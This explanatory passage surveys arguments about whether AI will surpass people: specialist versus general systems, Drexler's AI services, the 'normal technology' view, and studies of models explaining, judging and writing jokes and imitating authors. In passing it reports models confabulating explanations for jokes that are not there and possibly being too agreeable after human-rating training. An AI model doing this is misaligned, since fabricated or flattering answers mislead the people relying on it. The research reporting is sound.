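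Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer systems that predict a compact summary of a situation rather than every pixel or token. In a video of a street, for example, a system should predict whether the car will turn, since predicting how every leaf will move would be impossible and of little use. Such a system, known as a world model, could try out actions in simulation before taking them, which should help it handle unfamiliar tasks with little or no practice.

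This commits them to predicting that systems with world models will learn new tasks faster than language models do. They offer no experiment to support this prediction, and they say their wider argument does not depend on any one design. They expect machines to pass human level by methods such as playing against themselves, which don't require imitating anyone, but they object to the premise that the current training method will be enough.

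### People as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues mainly argue that human intelligence is not general, so AI should not aim to be general either. They say people think of themselves as general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and planning, and they can learn many other things, but only up to a point. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, yet he plays badly by the standard of an ordinary chess program. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest.

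They add that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer from ten yes-or-no facts must cover $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible cases, so there are $2^{1024}$ such rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorising it case by case.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited amounts of all three. The disagreement has little effect on whether AI will surpass people at most tasks, since those tasks are human ones. If anything, the idea that people are narrow specialists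 makes the claim easier to believe, because it implies that human ability is more limited.

Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to expect specialists to win. The most mathematical is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation methods in 1997. It shows that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a learner has seen the answers for 1,023 of the 1,024 cases above and has to guess the last. Half the rules that fit those answers give yes for the last case and half give no, so no method of guessing can be right more than half the time on average. To do better, a method needs assumptions about which rules are likely, and those assumptions will make it worse on other problems.

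The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that broad systems are impractical, because the tasks people care about are not a random sample of all possible problems. They share a physical world, a few thousand languages and the same basic arithmetic, and a system that learns these things for one task can use them in others. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, but they emphasise negative transfer, in which tasks compete for space in the network and training on one makes the system worse at another. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger in practice.

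Their other reasons concern efficiency. A system with a fixed amount of computing power can use all of it on one task or divide it among many. AlphaFold reached its accuracy on proteins because its makers designed the network, the data and the tests around that single problem. Planning for any situation also takes an enormous amount of computation, and a specialist can ignore most situations. This is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system would still benefit from training only on proteins.

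This leads to the paper's clearest prediction, that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not beat a specialist at either task. The general system could keep up, however, if it developed specialised parts internally and sent each task to the right one, as many large language models already do to some extent. This exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because a general system that won could count as a collection of specialists. Someone who buys one machine to do both jobs would not notice whether it was a general system or a collection of specialists.

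Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system would be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that no person can do, though they leave open which tasks count as useful. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that Chollet wanted to measure machines against human intelligence. Their goal is more ambitious than the claim that AI will exceed people at most tasks, so their argument for specialisation is about how AI will reach that level.

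### Many services instead of one system

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler had already described how specialised systems might do nearly every task. Drexler uses "service" to mean a system that delivers a particular result, such as a translated document or a circuit design, within limits on time and resources. The services are comprehensive when together they can do any task, including developing new services.

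The argument starts from how people develop AI, through tasks such as choosing data, designing a network and testing the result. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, which makes it faster and cheaper to build a service for any new purpose. Eventually, the automated development services can produce a new service almost on demand. Only the whole collection of services is general, much as a city's residents can together do every kind of job although no single resident can.

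Drexler thought the idea of a single all-purpose machine came from taking people as the model. A person learns and works with the same brain, but developers can train a system in one place and put a fixed copy to work in another. A service can also have very broad knowledge and still do only one job. A good translation service needs some knowledge of law, cookery and football, but it doesn't need to do anything except translate.

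Drexler accepts that AI may well surpass people at most or all tasks, and rejects only the assumption that one system would do it. A comprehensive set of AI services would meet a task-by-task definition of surpassing people, such as the one in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Morris and colleagues rate individual systems, so on their scale the same set might include many narrow superhuman systems but no AGI.

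On Drexler's view, broad ability will come from many separately developed systems, and a single general agent will add little to what they can do together. One difficulty is that the tasks in a long project depend on one another. An agent that remembers why a client rejected the first design may do better than a dozen services that each have information only about their own part. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act and learn from the results would outcompete systems that only answer requests.

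Since 2019, developers have got much of their models' breadth from a single pretraining run, which is not what Drexler described, though they do divide up the work afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter on the effects of AI, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a demonstration from May 2026 in which Google used a few dozen agents to build an operating system for about $917. The agents had specialised roles, including one that watched for cheating, but these came from the software around the model rather than from separate research projects. The demonstration therefore supports Drexler's picture of how AI would be organised more than his prediction about how developers would make it.

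### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did, over decades, and that people will stay in control of it. They accept much of the case for AI, including that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

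"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI affects the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws or changes in how firms are organised. Benchmarks mostly measure invention, but the economic effects depend on all four.

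Safety concerns slow the process wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in tests by its maker, the health software company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

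Learning is also slower in the real world than in a simulation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving let companies collect better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars could not safely practise as fast. Much of what people know at work is also unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

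Organisations take time to change even when a technology works. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and retrained and reorganised their workers. Electricity is an imperfect guide to AI, because software needs no new buildings and can reach a billion people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that availability isn't the same as use, and that people still have to change their habits. They dispute the popular belief that AI is spreading unusually fast.

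This argument affects versions of the claim that refer to the economy, but it doesn't contradict a claim only about what machines could do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to other work, some of which does not exist yet. The work covered by OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, would then change over time. AI could surpass people at most of what they were paid for in 2025 and still not meet the definition at that point.

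### Tasks where chance limits everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI can surpass people as completely as it does in chess. Chess rewards rapid calculation, which people are bad at. They argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the best that anyone could do.

A scoring rule for forecasts makes the idea more precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability $p$ given everything a forecaster could possibly know, and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

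$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Skill can reduce the first term to zero, but no forecaster can reduce the second, the irreducible error. Suppose the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning a match. A perfect forecaster would expect a score of 0.24, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* uses sport as an example for this reason, and suggests that even a superintelligence could do little better than a very simple rule.

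World politics seems to be more predictable than sport. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus improved on always guessing 50% by 0.13 points, compared with 0.04 for prediction markets on sports. These figures measure how much skill has already achieved, but we can't tell from them how much room for improvement is left, because nobody knows the true probability of an election result.

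Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The condition about self-interest matters because participants in many persuasion tests have to give up little or nothing. In one set of tests they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to decide whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. A system that did well on those tests might still be unable to persuade anyone to hand over their savings.

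Narayanan and Kapoor do not define "meaningfully", and they admit they are unsure how much to allow for human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience. An AI that won by a small but consistent margin therefore might or might not refute them. The implications of a draw depend on the version of the claim, because if chance limits people and machines to the same level of performance, AI can't be better than people at the task but could still do it far more cheaply.

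Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) replies that this misunderstands their view of human ability. They think human ability comes mostly from knowledge and tools, including AI, rather than from biology. The irreducible error can also change, since better opinion polls would lower it for everyone. They claim that forecasting doesn't need a huge amount of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple software can forecast almost as well as the available information allows.

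The claim that AI will surpass people usually compares a machine with people who don't have its help, but in this reply Narayanan and Kapoor compare a machine working alone with people who use machines. They could therefore be right even if AI beat every unaided forecaster, as long as a person with AI did at least as well as AI alone. But their prediction means little unless the person contributes something. In chess, by their own account, a person working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves.

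### Where the normal technology view stands in 2026

By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that there was growing evidence that agents were working for very long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck. This was consistent with their earlier position because, according to the 2025 guide, a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and a disappointing model should not make anyone less sceptical. They expect slow effects even if capabilities grow quickly. A drawback of this position is that most news about AI's abilities can't count against it, so the main tests have to come from the economy and from predictions such as the one on forecasting.

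Narayanan gave more weight to reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026). An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might do the same 70% correctly every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. An ordinary benchmark gives the same score in both cases. Narayanan's team measured models from three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

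Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without human involvement. This is one of the most testable statements of the view, because one general-purpose agent that companies trusted to run something dangerous on its own would count against it. But Narayanan expects reliability to improve, so such an agent would be less surprising in ten years.

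Narayanan also extends the argument about chance in the talk, noting that chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan thinks "a surprising number of tasks" are similar, with people already near the limit. Other tasks face obstacles outside the computer. A new drug may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, and better reasoning would not make patients respond any sooner. Narayanan does not say how many tasks are like weather forecasting, and without that number, readers cannot judge whether AI could surpass people at most tasks.

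Narayanan accepts that AI will keep improving at tasks whose answers a program can check. Narayanan thinks creativity is different because researchers don't know how to test it well, and language models seem nowhere near making the great discoveries that connect distant fields. Narayanan called these ideas hypotheses and allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Mathematics is hard to classify this way because a program can check a formal proof, but finding the proof can take much creativity.

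Narayanan makes one large exception to his framework, for a future break with past patterns, such as AI that improves itself without human help. Even then, he expects clinical trials, regulation and organisational habits to prevent any laboratory result from suddenly putting everyone out of work. But in the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

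## What explaining jokes shows

Supporters of the claim treat joke explanation as a sign of real understanding. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said of Google's PaLM in 2025, "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025), a survey of research on machine humour, quotes the remark and gives a reason to take explanations seriously. A program can score well at classifying texts as jokes through luck or superficial clues, but it is very unlikely to produce a coherent explanation by accident.

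### Explaining, judging and writing

Explaining a joke, judging which of two jokes is funnier, and writing one are different skills. In a *New Yorker* cartoon that illustrates the differences, a man in a suit with an American flag pin on his lapel speaks from a podium in a forest clearing. Aides stand behind him, and a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds watch. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote."

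This cartoon is part of HumorBench, a test in which a model reads a description of a cartoon and its caption, then explains the joke. To explain the weasel cartoon correctly, a model must state that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the caption is a pun on "weasel" as both the animal and the insult. This requires knowing the insult and connecting it with the setting. A reader who doesn't find the joke funny can explain it just as well as one who does.

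Judging whether one caption is funnier than another requires knowing the audience. The same joke may do well with *New Yorker* readers and badly with teenagers, so the question has no right answer until someone specifies whose taste counts.

Writing the caption is harder still, because the writer starts with only the picture and has to find a line that is surprising but makes sense a moment later. *Who's Laughing Now?* argues that language model training works against this. Pretraining favours likely words, and a joke depends on words the listener did not expect.

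### PaLM and the first caption studies

In April 2022, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and was one of the largest language models of its time. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, illustrated its abilities with a joke about a whale that joins one of Google's computer chip teams. The joke depends on the word "pod", which can mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's chips, and PaLM's explanation gave both meanings. Narang and Chowdhery wrote that PaLM could explain new jokes that were not on the web, which would mean it had not memorised the explanations.

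The evidence was limited, however. Google's researchers chose the few jokes they published and did not say how often PaLM failed. Their prompt also began with two worked examples, each a joke followed by its explanation, so the model had a pattern to copy. The demonstration showed that a language model could explain a joke, but not how reliably PaLM could do so.

Later that year, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), made a proper test from more than a decade of the *New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers supply a caption for a cartoon. The test had three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, picking the better caption, and explaining why a caption was funny. In the matching task, the best model that worked from the pictures chose correctly from five options 62% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Some of that gap may have come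 from misreading the pictures rather than missing the jokes.

In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting found that ChatGPT explained wordplay impressively well, but that it made up convincing explanations when a text wasn't funny or when it had no valid explanation.

### HumorBench

By 2025, models had improved enough that researchers needed a harder test. That July, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) introduced HumorBench in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*. They collected about 300 captioned cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest and the cartoon library Cartoonstock, and listed one to three points that any correct explanation of each would have to contain. They removed or rewrote the vague points, which left 499. A former chief cartoon editor of the *New Yorker* checked 30 of these and approved them all. The models were given written descriptions instead of pictures,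 so mistakes in interpreting images could not lower their scores.

OpenAI's o3 made 87.5% of the required points. Other leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, made about 80%. Narad and colleagues do not give a human score, so HumorBench cannot show whether any of these models had reached human level.

They also made a hard subset of the 100 points that models missed most often, and no model scored above 60% on it. Low scores were partly inevitable, because the researchers chose points these same models had missed. In one cartoon, a distressed elf tells two colleagues about a message from Santa that goes "way, way beyond jolly". None of the models explained that Santa was a boss making an advance on an employee, perhaps because their safety training discouraged them from mentioning it. In another, two women drinking tea watch a man sitting on a giant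 egg, and one doesn't know how to tell him it isn't his. Only 27% of the models stated that humans don't lay eggs. Many people might also leave this out because it is so obvious.

A language model, GPT-4o, did the marking. It agreed with human experts on 92% of 300 judgements. It passed 14.8% of the answers that should have failed and failed 6.5% of those that should have passed, so Narad and colleagues call it lenient and treat the scores as upper bounds. But that does not follow for the best models. If a model really makes a share $p$ of the points, the grader will on average report a score of

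$$s = 0.935\,p + 0.148\,(1-p)$$

This correction raises o3's score from 87.5% to about 92%. A model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers that the grader could mistakenly pass, so right answers that are mistakenly failed matter more. On the hard subset, where o3 was wrong more often, the same correction lowers its score from 60% to 57%. These corrections are rough because the experts checked answers from three other models.

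A more serious problem is that the grader is instructed not to penalise extra details, so a model could give four interpretations of a caption, one of them right, and still get full marks.

### Whether training on mathematics helps with jokes

HumorBench is especially relevant to the claim because of what it suggests about transfer, where training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on another. If training on mathematics makes a model better at explaining cartoons, the two abilities are less separate than they seem.

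Narad and colleagues first compared how different tests ranked the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in exactly the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. The correlation between HumorBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.74. With Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles it was 0.94.

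The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because six models would give it if the two rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours. In that case $\sum d^2$ is 2, and the formula gives $1 - 12/210$, or 0.94. Narad and colleagues had left out OpenAI's o-series models because the published ARC-AGI scores for those models came from versions tuned for that test. With those models included, the correlation fell to 0.65. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in 17. Correlations like these could also arise simply because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything.

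Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its general model, V3, using mathematical and scientific problems with checkable answers. On HumorBench's hard subset, V3 scored 40% and R1-Zero scored 51%. R1, whose training also covered material such as reading comprehension, scored the same as R1-Zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 also got better at explaining jokes after training only on mathematics and code.

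None of that training rewarded a model for explaining jokes. The models plausibly improved because they learned to try an interpretation, drop it if it did not fit and try another, which helps with both equations and captions. They would still have learned from pretraining that people call politicians weasels. If this is right, it is evidence that checkable rewards can also improve skills a program cannot check.

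Longer answers may explain part of the gain. R1-Zero and the Phi-4 reasoning model included their working in their answers, and the grader read up to 1,000 tokens of it, although the instructions asked for fewer than 200 words. An answer that goes through several interpretations is more likely to mention the required point. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because R1 improved as much as R1-Zero without showing its working, but R1's training was also broader. More working did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could do a little working before answering, then fell when it was allowed more.

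Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, tested whether training on a task closer to joking would affect other abilities. They trained three small models on a simplified version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single-word clue that links several words on a board, and a teammate guesses those words. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. A good clue takes imagination, but a program can check whether the guesses are right. The training did affect other abilities, but the direction depended on the model's size. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, improved modestly on eight of ten creativity tests and got slightly worse at reasoning, while the two smaller ones improved at reasoning but became less creative.

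### Explaining jokes that are not there

HumorBench contains only real jokes, so a model that finds a joke in everything would not lose marks for it. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), Zangari and Marcuzzo tested for this habit by spoiling each of 200 puns in four ways. One of the puns is that long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon, which sounds like "drag on". The spoiled versions replace "dragon" with "wyvern" (a similar creature), "prolong" (close in meaning to "drag on"), "brag gone" (similar in sound) and "tick" (a random word). The models had to say whether each sentence contained a pun.

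GPT-4o did best of the seven models overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the versions that sounded similar. Even in its best category, versions like "prolong", it rejected only 59%. In another pun, the researchers changed the word "attention" to "ukulele", and GPT-4o still found a pun and explained it. The models correctly rejected over 80% of randomly generated sentences, and mostly went wrong when a sentence had the familiar structure of a joke.

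Zangari and Marcuzzo tested this more directly with six common pun patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Half of the 1,200 sentences were puns, and half followed the same patterns without being puns. R1 recognised 98% of the puns, but its scores imply that it also labelled about 43% of the other sentences as puns. Native English speakers reviewed 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 50, GPT-4o had paired words that did not sound or look enough alike to make a pun, and in 66 it had given a word a meaning that the sentence did not support.

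These failures resemble those of the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which can handle only messages like those it has seen. But other causes are possible. One is that language models process tokens, which contain little direct information about how words sound. Zangari and Marcuzzo also suspect that training on human ratings makes models too agreeable, so that a question about a pun leads them to produce one. Or the models may have recognised the original pun and corrected the text without saying so, in which case they would have understood the joke but failed to check the actual wording.

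The kind of joke also makes a difference. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Loakman, Thorne and Lin asked eight models to explain 600 jokes of four kinds: puns on one word with two meanings, puns on two words that sound alike, Reddit jokes that needed only common sense, and Reddit jokes that referred to particular people and events. One of the researchers graded all 4,800 explanations for accuracy and completeness, and outside graders agreed with about 80% of the pass-or-fail verdicts in a sample.

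None of the models could reliably explain all four kinds of joke. Puns on one word with two meanings were easiest, and jokes about news and popular culture were hardest. One of these jokes says that Tide, the detergent brand, could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of its new teenage snack market. It refers to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat detergent capsules. Of the answers Loakman and colleagues show, all those from full-size models mentioned the craze, while GPT-4o Mini's answer attributed the joke to teenagers being messy eaters. Across the whole study, the odds of a good explanation were about five and a half times higher for the larger version of a model than for the smaller one. This supports the premise that abilities rise with resources, at least for jokes that depend on knowing many facts.

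Two of the eight models had been trained to reason, and they did no better than most of the others. This seems to contradict HumorBench, but the two studies tested models trained in different ways. The two reasoning models here were versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers, and they had not gone through R1's reinforcement learning.

All these failure rates are a poor guide to the systems of December 2026. GPT-4o, the best model in both *Pun Unintended* and *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, came out in 2024, and o3 came out in April 2025. Scores on other hard tests have risen a lot since then. Research on newer models has focused more on judging and writing jokes than on explaining them.

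### Judging which joke is funnier

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tested how well models judge captions from the *New Yorker* contest, where thousands of readers vote on them. Each test paired two captions for the same cartoon, one from the ten most popular and one ranked around 1,000th, and the model had to choose the funnier one. GPT-4o picked the more popular one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

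Good explanations did little to help models pick the more popular caption. A humour expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview explained over 85% of captions well, yet the full o1 picked the more popular caption only 69% of the time. In small trials, GPT-4o seemed to improve to about 76% when given o1-preview's explanations and told to judge like a particular kind of reader. But in the larger final test, it scored only 67% with the same help.

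Training on the crowd's votes worked much better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, and it scored 82.4% on 100 other cartoons. They also tested five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors.

| Judge | Top ten against about 1,000th | About 30th against about 300th |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
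| GPT-4o trained on crowd votes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o without that training | 67.3% | 53.9% |

The trained model therefore did slightly better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best one, Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. The paper is inconsistent about this. One passage cites these results for an expert accuracy of 90%, a figure they don't contain, and according to one of its captions, the model beat even the best expert. The comparison is imprecise because each expert judged only 50 pairs of each kind. The experts' easier pairs always included the winning caption, which may have made their task a little easier than the model's.

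The result suggests that GPT-4o lacked information about this audience's taste, which a few thousand examples could supply. It also fits Chollet's account of skill gained from data. Developers would need votes from each new audience, unless models learn to predict the taste of people whose votes they were not given.

Newer models do not seem to have solved this problem. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on Cards Against Humanity, a party game with deliberately crude humour. A player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Over 4,947 rounds, the models chose the same card as the human player only 13% to 18% of the time. Picking at random would match 10% of the time, and picking the most popular card would match 19%.

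It's hard to say how bad this is, because the data don't show how often two people would choose the same card. Even a program trained on players' choices matched them only 20% of the time, so much of the remaining variation may be individual taste that nobody could predict. The models matched each other more often, between 21% and 45% of the time, partly because they tended to choose the same topics. Most of them chose cards about bodily functions and sex more often than people did, and all of them chose cards about politics less often. Some also tended to choose cards in particular positions in the list, which has nothing to do with humour.

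### Writing jokes

Comparisons between jokes by models and jokes by people give mixed results. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of AI stand-up comedy, cites an earlier evaluation that found the two about equally funny across several formats. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2026), by Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, makes a more detailed comparison using Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. For a prompt about a taxi driver who has achieved enlightenment, one reply has the driver offer to make the traffic jam "disappear".

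Sakabe and colleagues took 200 prompts from two Oogiri websites, where users vote for the best replies, and asked three models to write replies. Japanese speakers then rated the human and model replies for funniness from 0 to 4. The winning human replies averaged 2.56, while those with a middling number of votes averaged 1.91 and those with the fewest averaged 1.23. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.80, a little below the middling human replies. GPT-4.1 scored 1.62 when it tried to be funny and 0.98 when it answered seriously, so its attempts at humour had some effect.

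Comparing the models with the winning replies puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model wrote one reply per prompt, while the winning human reply was the best of at least ten and often more than a hundred. A model could write a hundred replies in a minute, but it would then have to choose the funniest, so its weak judgement of humour also limits its writing. When Sakabe and colleagues asked the models to rate replies, the models gave most weight to novelty, whereas people gave most weight to whether they could relate to the joke.

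*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 37 teams built systems to write jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, and people voted on pairs of jokes. The jokes had to use rare combinations of words or refer to recent headlines, so that systems could not repeat old ones. For comparison, the organisers entered Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general model, with simple prompts. It tied for first place in every part of the contest with systems that used elaborate methods.

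The contest is evidence against the idea that specialised systems will beat general ones, at least in this field and at this level of effort. But it compared systems only with each other, so a tie for first place does not show that any of them was as funny as a good human writer.

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) reports a result more favourable to specialists. Ajayi and Mitra ranked nine models by their jokes, and a model with only 7 billion weights that they had trained for humour did about as well as some far larger ones. But the judges were also language models. Ajayi and Mitra found that no language model judged humour reliably by default, and that some favoured jokes by models from their own family. They reduced these problems by making each judge analyse how the jokes worked before choosing, and two different judges then produced very similar rankings. But Fettach and colleagues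 found that models tend to prefer the same jokes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that people would agree.

### What would settle the question

The gap between o1-preview's explanations and o1's judgement is evidence against the idea that explaining jokes is AI-complete, meaning that a model that could do it well should also be able to do everything else that needs general intelligence. Even within humour, a model can have one skill and lack a closely related one, so skill at explaining jokes is weak evidence that the same model could run a business or repair an engine. It is much better evidence for the more modest claim that one training method can produce abilities nobody programmed. PaLM's developers did not write a theory of puns, and DeepSeek improved its model's explanations without training it on humour.

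A better test of understanding would use jokes written after the models' training had ended, each paired with a version spoiled by a small change. Models and people would work under the same conditions, explaining the real joke and saying what the spoiled one lacked. They would get a mark only for getting both right, so a model that found a joke in everything, or in nothing, would score zero. If the leading models matched people on hundreds of these pairs, those who think language models only imitate would have to explain how models could do this by imitation.

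Testing for broad ability would take a second experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics, give another copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, and limit both to answers of the same length. They would then test both on explaining, judging and writing jokes. If the copy trained on mathematics was better at all three, that would be strong evidence of a general ability. If it was better only at explaining, that would suggest the training had helped only with working through clues. If limiting the length removed the improvement, the transfer reported in HumorBench probably came only from longer answers.

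## What imitating an author's style shows

A model can explain a joke in a few sentences, but to imitate an author it has to match several features of the writing at once. It has to use the author's vocabulary and sentence rhythm, pick the subjects and details the author would have picked, and take the same attitude to them. It has to do this throughout a passage the author never wrote, since otherwise copying would be enough. An imitation of Hemingway that gushed about a sunset in short, plain sentences would match his rhythm but not his attitude.

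Some people think a successful imitation shows that the model contains a detailed picture of how a particular person writes and thinks. Others think it shows only that the model can reproduce surface features, such as favourite words and punctuation, which a program can do without having anything like the author's reasons for choosing them.

### How a text predictor imitates a writer

The ability to imitate an author follows almost directly from pretraining, because an author's next word is easier to predict once the model has inferred who is writing. After a few lines of Edgar Allan Poe, "yore" is a much more likely word than it would be in a car manual. To get an imitation, a user only has to supply an opening that the author's own words would naturally follow.

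Binks (2022), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, had GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, imitate Poe. Binks gave it an announcement that an unpublished Poe poem had been discovered and that some scholars thought it might be better than his other work, followed by the title "The Whisperer". GPT-3 wrote sixteen lines addressed to the goddess Pallas. Binks noted that the first line came from "The Raven" but thought the rest was original. The poem has Poe's antique vocabulary and solemn tone, but it hardly rhymes, and heavy rhyme is one of the most recognisable features of "The Raven". This was GPT-3's first attempt, though Binks warned that the model often produced duds.

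Users can also put samples of the author's work in the prompt, or they can fine-tune the model on that work. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $s$ for the samples, the two methods produce each token $x_t$ from different probabilities:

$$\text{prompting: } p_{\theta}(x_t \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) \qquad \text{fine-tuning: } p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Prompting adds information to the model's input without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, so that the model learns the author's habits. The difference matters because developers have already trained chatbots to be clear and agreeable. Fine-tuning can partly undo that training, whereas a few samples in a prompt have to overcome it.

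### ChatGPT's poems and their readers

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a widely reported study of AI poetry. They had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, imitate Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They used a one-line prompt asking for a short poem in the poet's style and kept the first five results for each poet, regardless of quality.

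According to a press release from Nature Asia, 1,634 people tried to tell five real poems from five AI imitations. They did slightly worse than chance, and the five poems they thought least likely to be written by humans were all by real poets. Another 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Those who weren't told who or what wrote the poems gave the imitations higher ratings. Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the imitations because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine-generated nonsense.

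Most of these readers knew too little about the poets to judge an imitation. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) points out that 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most, and that two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. But the more experienced readers did no better. Davis thinks the participants also had a false idea of what AI poetry was like, and would have scored very well after seeing five examples of each kind.

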